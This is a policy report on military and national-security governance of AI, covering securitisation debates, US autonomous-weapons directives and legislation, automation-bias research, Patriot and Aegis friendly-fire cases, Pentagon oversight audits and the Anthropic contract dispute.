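Security institutions could talk mostly about rivals and still attend to other harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises governments for setting up task forces for hypothetical future systems while laws on labour and algorithmic surveillance become increasingly inadequate. But its criticism is aimed at talk of human extinction, which comes largely from scientists, so it tells us little about security agencies. *Against the new space race* is more relevant. It argues that comparing AI to the space race favours narrow, short-term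 economic interests over society's longer-term needs. Rendall and colleagues add that the second Trump administration, which wants global dominance in AI, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers intended.

The best reply is that governments can pay attention to more than one thing, so a labour ministry can keep working on AI when the defence ministry takes an interest. Biden's order covered civil rights, competition and labour as well as national security dangers. The objection is strongest where a security body controls the budget or makes the final decision, because it then has to weigh harms outside its remit against the ones it was set up to address.

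### Cooperation on shared dangers

States share some of the dangers of AI, such as engineered pandemics and systems that escape human control. But if a government describes AI mainly as a contest with an enemy, anyone who talks to the enemy can look disloyal. Transformer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

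Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite research by Nathan Sears on earlier attempts to make states treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. Sears concluded that these attempts failed mainly because the great powers put their own power and security first.

However, a measure that a state takes in its own interest can also protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears biological attack and requires its AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which reduces the danger abroad too. A state that makes its companies guard their models against foreign spies may also keep the models from terrorists. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty.

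Enemies can even help each other directly. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans were safer if no rogue Soviet officer could launch a missile. Rendall and colleagues think the same logic applies to research on keeping advanced AI under control, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. A security framing therefore leaves much more room for cooperation when the feared danger is an accident or a terrorist than when it is the other government's success. Some room may remain even then, because in the same week that Transformer described Bessent's remark, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with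 Bessent leading the American side.

Campaigners also use the language of threat to promote cooperation, and it may fail them too. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, *AI & Society*, 2023) argues that it failed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Non-governmental organisations formed the campaign in 2012 to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They modelled it on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, each of which won a treaty in much less than a decade. After ten years it had not won one, and Solovyeva and Hynek blame what they call over-securitisation, which works through two mechanisms.

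Hybridisation broadens support for the cause. The campaign brought together almost 200 organisations and won over several governments, thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel peace laureates. It needed a message that all of them could understand, and "killer robots" was easier to grasp than a technical definition.

Grafting, which scholars of weapons bans generally define as attaching a new prohibition to an existing fear or taboo, deepens the sense of insecurity. Solovyeva and Hynek think much of the imagery in this case came from science fiction, especially *The Terminator*. Each mechanism increased both support and alarm, as campaigners wanted. But the public got a distorted picture of the weapons, and governments that opposed a ban found the demand for one easier to dismiss.

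Autonomous weapons are hard to define. Solovyeva and Hynek use the term only for a system that adapts to its surroundings and can choose to attack a human being. They exclude drones that hunt for enemy radars, because these follow a script and attack equipment. This report's broader definition includes those drones. Solovyeva and Hynek don't oppose a ban, but they suggest that a more technical debate, aimed at the minimum everyone can accept, would achieve more.

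The later talks partly support their thesis. There was still no ban in November 2026. Governments in Geneva agreed that month to start drafting rules without deciding whether these would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. That is close to the modest approach Solovyeva and Hynek recommended, but it also shows that more than a decade of talk about killer robots had not made negotiation impossible.

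But the need for consensus, rather than the campaign's message, may have held the talks up. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties left the UN forum that works by consensus, and concluded their treaties without the United States, Russia or China. The talks on autonomous weapons stayed in that forum, where a single government can block agreement. This explanation fits blinding lasers less well, because states banned them in the same forum, though armed forces had far less use for them than they have for autonomy. A fair test would need a similar campaign with a calmer message, and there hasn't been one.

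### Ordinary institutions and resilience

The last objection is that a country can do more about AI by strengthening its ordinary institutions than by trying to control who has the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their announcement of a new research organisation. They sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects.

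Many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first question and no to the second, since they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group, because these critics try to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI down. Other people answer no to the first and yes to the second, and defend existing professions and rules as if nothing about them should change. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they did not mean that AI was minor when they called it normal.

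Their announcement matters for security policy, though that isn't its subject, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, governments can't rely mainly on keeping such models from rivals and criminals, and have to limit the damage that people can do with them. Kapoor and colleagues call this resilience, and consider it the most neglected defence. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, whichever model the customer used and wherever it was built. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better able to survive a cyberattack, and doesn't need to know whether a foreign army, a criminal gang or a malfunction caused it, whereas deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish.

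The main difficulty with this case is that if organisations change slowly, as it assumes, they will also be slow to adopt defences. A hospital may need years to replace its old software, while an attacker needs only one new model and doesn't have to wait for approval. Resilience could lag behind the danger for a long time, and restrictions on the most dangerous models might give defenders time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows whether, or how, governments could make advanced AI help defenders more than attackers.

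Security institutions also work on resilience, so the two aren't really alternatives. CISA, one of the three agencies that accused Chinese companies of copying American models, helps protect power stations and government networks. And resilience at home does little to help a naval officer who must decide in under a minute whether the aircraft on a screen is hostile. Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for military AI in their earlier essay, and their case for ordinary institutions leaves open how armed forces should control it.

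## How do armed forces try to keep people responsible for what AI does?

Armed forces rely mainly on internal rules about who must approve a weapon, how engineers must test it and what its operators must be able to do. The most detailed public set is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 version the first major update since then in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). But an official quoted by the Department of Defense described it as "a clarification, not a major change".

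### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapon systems or require a human in the loop, though people often take it to mean that someone must approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible word because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, if they have a good idea of what it will do there.

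Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the update missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity. The standard is vague for a practical reason, since a gun that stops incoming missiles is useless if it has to wait for human approval. But without a clear definition, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the standard.

Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to turn it off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Whoever authorises, directs or operates it must follow the law of war. The directive also asks developers to minimise failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while ensuring the weapon can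 still carry out its mission.

### The senior review

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that hunts for enemy radars. Officials first have to decide whether the drone is autonomous. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A class of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. No operator has selected the particular radars this drone will attack, so it is autonomous.

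Officials then check whether it qualifies for an exemption. The directive has four:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people;
- similar supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

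The radar-hunting drone attacks equipment, but it isn't defending anything and its force is lethal, so it needs a senior review.

The first review takes place before formal development. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps the drone within its intended time and area, accounts for the risk to bystanders, and guards against failure and tampering. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for testing and for following the department's ethical principles on AI.

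If they agree, engineers build and test the drone. It then needs a second review before any unit can use it, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. By then the military must have shown that trained operators can use the drone with proper judgment, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Someone must also be watching for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. If the military later makes a substantial change to the drone's algorithms, mission or targets, the drone must go through both reviews again.

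A working group prepares the file for each review. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that senior reviewers are still "ultimately making the call". One clear strength of this process is that named people have to approve a weapon before it can hurt anyone. The directive is much less useful after an accident, because it doesn't settle whether the reviewers, the commander or the operator should be held responsible when a weapon works as approved but still kills the wrong people.

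The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review. But the directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or software that isn't part of a weapon.

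### The 2026 dispute over definitions

Details of this process may since have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them, which is a looser requirement than human approval of each action. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

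The order to update the directive started a debate about what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should cover more than the drone or missile. It wants software to count as a weapon system in its own right, because software now combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions cause problems but would update them rather than replace them.

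The choice of definition affects which systems get a senior review. Under the 2023 text, software can find, track and rank targets without making a weapon autonomous, as long as an operator controls which ones to attack. That control could be slight in Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) cites a report in *The New Yorker* that a person needed only four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. If one of those clicks selects the target, a missile fired this way is semi-autonomous, so no senior official has to review the combination of software and missile.

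A wider definition would close that gap, but developers change software constantly, and three senior officials can't re-examine a targeting program every time it gets new data. They would either hold up updates or start signing without reading. A wider definition is also not necessarily stricter, because CSIS wants the armed forces to integrate this software more fully through doctrine, training and closer work with industry.

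### What Congress proposed

In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its own rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that these rules would write the directive's review process into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". As part of this, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, intervene or terminate its actions, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

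Those records could matter most. A stop button is little use to an operator who doesn't know anything is wrong, but after an accident a record could show investigators whether the software misread an image, the database was out of date or a person ignored a warning. It would have to capture both what the operator saw and what the software calculated. Even then, the "logic" of a modern image classifier may consist of millions of numbers that no investigator can interpret.

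The committee also proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and offer some of the same lessons. Another provision would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned.

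The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, which may help explain why the Republican majority accepted rules based largely on a Democratic bill. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, a Michigan senator said that including the rules in the base text of the committee's bill showed agreement between the parties. The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update its directive but left it more discretion. ARI, an advocacy group, complained that the House had not strengthened the requirements for human oversight.

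Putting the rules into law would make them harder to undo. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that drew on the committee's bill and the bill the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research, including testing. None of their section headings mentions human judgment over force, means of termination, targeting records, AI incidents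 or nuclear launch. The closest are a repository for tests and evaluations, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The Senate's rules could still appear under a later title, so these headings don't show whether negotiators kept or dropped any of the five proposals.

### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a similarly flexible phrase in its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean real-time supervision, or limits that people set before the weapon starts. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess its ethical risks. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. *The United Kingdom's Military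 AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces put AI into practice. It also raises Britain's reliance on American technology, a problem that national rules can't easily solve. A British officer may be formally responsible for a system that only a foreign supplier fully understands.

China says people must keep control of weapons, but it has proposed banning only a narrow group of them. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of a fully autonomous lethal weapon, including having no human control throughout a mission, being impossible to stop once started, and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, and adding an off switch would take a weapon outside the description. In 2022 China distinguished "unacceptable" weapons of this kind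 from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous if people can always control them. It has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who must approve a weapon, so outsiders can't tell how its armed forces apply the principle of human control. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence.

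### Does the person really judge?

All these rules assume that people with the authority to stop a machine will do so when they should. Tsotniashvili wants oversight to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial", and psychologists have been studying the difference since long before today's AI systems existed.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simple flight simulation and asked them to keep a marker on target while watching a set of gauges and responding to certain readings. Some of the students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The aid was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges always were.

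When the aid failed to mention something that the gauges showed, students who had the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though the correct information was in front of them. The researchers called the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. A soldier would make an error of omission by overlooking an aircraft because the software didn't flag it, and an error of commission by firing at a friendly aircraft because the software labelled it hostile.

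Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Students in a laboratory have little training and little to lose, but Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had already found both kinds of error in a 1998 simulator study of 25 professional airline pilots.

Most military rules assume that accountability helps, and these researchers also tested that assumption. In an experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors. But telling the professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel responsible. Writing "ultimate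 human responsibility" into a law may therefore do little unless training also changes how operators see their job.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, ran a larger experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in a series of images were friendly or hostile. They first answered by themselves, and many then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

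In the survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its suggestions. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introductory course could therefore lead some military operators to trust AI too much. The survey can't show how large the effect would be among soldiers, because most participants were civilians and no lives depended on their answers. It also compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it doesn't prove that teaching the same people more would change their trust in the same way.

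### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than learning from data as much modern AI does, but its operators face the same problem of deciding when to trust its output.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men on board.

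A person made that decision, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented it. The British board of inquiry found several causes that were in place before the aircraft appeared. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have had. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

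About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The last case, on 2 April, involved a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people would have more control. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes what happened next. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, possibly because of interference between radars. Its headquarters told it to bring the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge had the authority to stop the attack but didn't realise that their order had started it. The interceptors hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot,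 Lieutenant Nathan White.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriot air defense system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very small error rate was likely to get someone killed. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

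The Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles, and its modes range from manual to fully automatic. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare the two systems and argue that the services approached similar automation differently. The Army treated automatic operation as normal and expected operators to step in when something went wrong. The Navy expected crews to direct the system and hand over more of the work only when the situation required it.

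Aegis crews keep people responsible partly through "doctrine statements", rules that the ship's commander approves in advance. One such rule might let the system fire by itself at anything that approaches from a certain direction at a missile's speed, but require a person to approve firing at any other target. Scharre reports that crews write and test these rules before they deploy, so they have to think about what the automation will do and where it could go wrong. The captain can therefore exercise a good deal of judgment before an attack, when there is more time. Crews can also turn a key that physically prevents the ship from firing.

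The comparison supports CSET's view that training and doctrine matter as well as technology, but it can't show how much. An Aegis ship has a large crew and a captain on board, while a Patriot battery may depend on a few junior soldiers and a radio link. The two systems also faced different conditions in 2003, so the Navy's better record in that war may be partly due to luck.

In 1988 an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, made a worse mistake than either Patriot battery when it shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and believed a fighter was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis data correctly showed an aircraft climbing. These operators needed to trust the machine more. The Navy responded with years of research into how people make decisions under stress.

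Directive 3000.09 would probably not require a senior review of a new missile-defence system like either of these, because the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that protect people from sudden attacks by equipment. The service that bought the system would still have to certify that its operators were properly trained, but three senior officials would not have to ask whether the training had taught operators when to doubt what the screen shows.

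## Who runs military AI, and does oversight keep pace?

People have to apply the rules about human judgment, so it matters who is in charge. A defence ministry can make a central office responsible for AI, leave it to the army, navy and air force, or set up a separate command. The United States has a central office but leaves most of the work to the services, and in September 2026 it announced a separate command as well.

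### What each arrangement gains and loses

Suppose an army and a navy both want software that recognises vehicles in drone video. A central office can buy it once, test it against a single standard, and hire specialists whom neither service could find alone. If the software fails, ministers know whom to ask. But the office is far removed from the people who use the software, and it needs a powerful head to make the services cooperate.

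If each service runs its own AI, the navy can adapt its software to handle glare on the water without asking anyone's permission. The officers who field the software also answer for how it performs. But the army and navy may pay twice for the same thing, the navy may never hear about a fault that the army found, and each service judges its own work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned in 2023 that the Pentagon's "fragmented approach" to buying AI risked waste, Inside Defense reported.

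A separate drone command puts operators, engineers and money under one commander, so a unit that reports a fault could get a fix within days. It can also build expertise by letting people spend their whole careers in the field. But a commander who has to field drones quickly has a reason to test them less thoroughly. Another drawback is that the drones have to work with ships and tanks that belong to other parts of the military.

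Whichever arrangement a country chooses, oversight depends heavily on whether someone who isn't under pressure to field a system can test it and hold it back.

### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Pentagon's central AI office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced an earlier AI centre in 2022. Its head used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest official. In August 2025 the department placed the office under its under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026.

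The move put AI in the same organisation as the Pentagon's other new technology, but the office no longer reports directly to the department's top leaders. The move also concentrated several roles in the under secretary, who now supervises the office meant to spread AI and oversee its responsible use, and takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons.

CDAO writes guidance and provides training, while the services and agencies put most of that guidance into practice. Its oversight work is called "Responsible AI". The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, turned them into six broad tenets in 2021, and in 2022 published a plan with 64 tasks, from developing tools to training staff. Officials presented this work as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that soldiers will use software they have reason to trust.

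### Orders to go faster

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" in a strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He set up seven projects, each with a single leader who reports progress every month. One develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to support everything from planning a campaign to attacking a target. Another, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial AI models.

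Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth named testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The board's powers could matter for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a statute. The strategy leaves open whether the board, as well as the deputy secretary, could waive the directive's senior reviews. Defense One (2026) criticised the strategy for leaving out the department's ethical principles for AI.

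Kane and Chaudhry, who work on AI policy, agree in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that many of the old barriers had to be removed. But they report that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects and had made no public statement about their progress.

President Trump's order of 5 June, NSPM-11, extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to adoption first. The White House text forbids unlawful surveillance and gave officials 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing AI. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office to make sure systems are reliable and provides no money for the work. The civil liberties group EPIC dismisses the order's language on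 rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

GenAI.mil is the clearest sign that adoption has sped up. It had 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to the Pentagon's technology chief in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Much of the known use is office work, such as writing personnel evaluations, medal citations and reports mandated by Congress. Errors in this work are less dangerous than a bad target recommendation, which can kill people, so the number of users is a poor measure of risk in combat.

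Hegseth told CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help with missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Usage is much easier to count than help with a mission, so a popular but unreliable tool could still get funding.

### A command for drones and robots

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia. It is meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star commander, the highest rank in peacetime. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth wants to combine buying equipment with using it, so that front-line units have more say over money and design. The closest precedent is probably Special Operations Command, created in 1987, which can buy its own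 specialised equipment.

The Pentagon can't fully establish the Autonomous Warfare Command by itself, because a new combatant command needs legislation. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the command. Under their 30 November memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the team is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

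According to the memo, if Congress doesn't act in time, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Some of the work could then go ahead, but the command would start without a debate in which legislators could ask who will test its drones. Neither Hegseth's announcement nor the reported milestones specify who will. Software that recommends targets for crewed aircraft or artillery doesn't obviously belong to a drone command, so the United States will probably have all three arrangements at once, with some systems not clearly covered by any of them.

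### What the auditors found

GAO's audit is the best public evidence on whether oversight has kept up. According to CDAO's own records, 29 of the 64 Responsible AI tasks were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's timetable, which called for 56 per cent of the tasks to be complete by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76 per cent a year later and 84 per cent by the end of September 2026. Just under 55 per cent were complete in April, so the department had still not met its fiscal year 2024 target 18 months after the deadline.

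As of February 2026, the division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while CDAO reorganised. Kane and Chaudhry say the division had begun to improve its testing processes in the spring, but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

The council in which the services and agencies discuss Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that they could have used each other's help with. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

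According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that CDAO tracked which tasks were complete but had no metrics for how well the department was putting Responsible AI into practice. This may be the most serious finding, because CDAO could finish all 64 tasks without knowing whether they had produced systems that soldiers can trust.

A useful measure would compare the software with people doing the same job. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps made this comparison for the targeting software Maven. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the latest public results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may be much better by now, but no newer figures are public.

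GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output once it was in use. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. The other four had not, which could mean they hadn't looked very hard. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that it can't see enough of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

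The survey's ten projects can't represent a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Nine of the ten organisations had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, which carries less weight than a formal instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

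GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, and the council stopped meeting before he took office. The audit therefore shows that oversight was already weak when the push for speed began, but it can't show how much the push has weakened oversight since.

The Pentagon agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit appeared. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and cooperation, which were still open in May.

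Independent testers are short of people as well. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the officials who buy them. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut that office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress had authorised a place to test AI safely, a team to evaluate it and a committee to settle who is accountable for it. When Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026, none of the three existed, although their deadlines had passed.

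Supporters of faster adoption can fairly reply that oversight has drawbacks. A Carnegie Endowment report (2026) lists testing requirements and oversight constraints among eight obstacles to military AI. Approving software for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the model is out of date.

But that approval mainly checks whether the software endangers the network. Kane and Chaudhry would speed it up and keep a separate test of whether the model does what its maker claims. This seems right given the department's own aims, since a commander who has seen a model pass a hard test is more likely to use it. The Pentagon, though, currently relies largely on the makers' own test results.

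### The dispute with Anthropic

If the government can't fully check the AI it buys, the companies that make it may try to set their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

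In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon argued that the law should determine what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to add restrictions. This is a serious argument because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. A practical worry is that a company that controls a model might alter it or cut it off during an operation. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to ensure that no company could do this without the government's knowledge and approval.

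Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Accepting a clause that limited the Pentagon to lawful uses would have removed the company's limit on autonomous weapons without replacing it with a ban, because Directive 3000.09 permits them after a senior review. The law does restrict surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic would have had to rely on the government's interpretation of it.

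On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", although the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, because the department reasoned that their use of it could expose its systems to the same risk.

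Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She held that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on how to use AI, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

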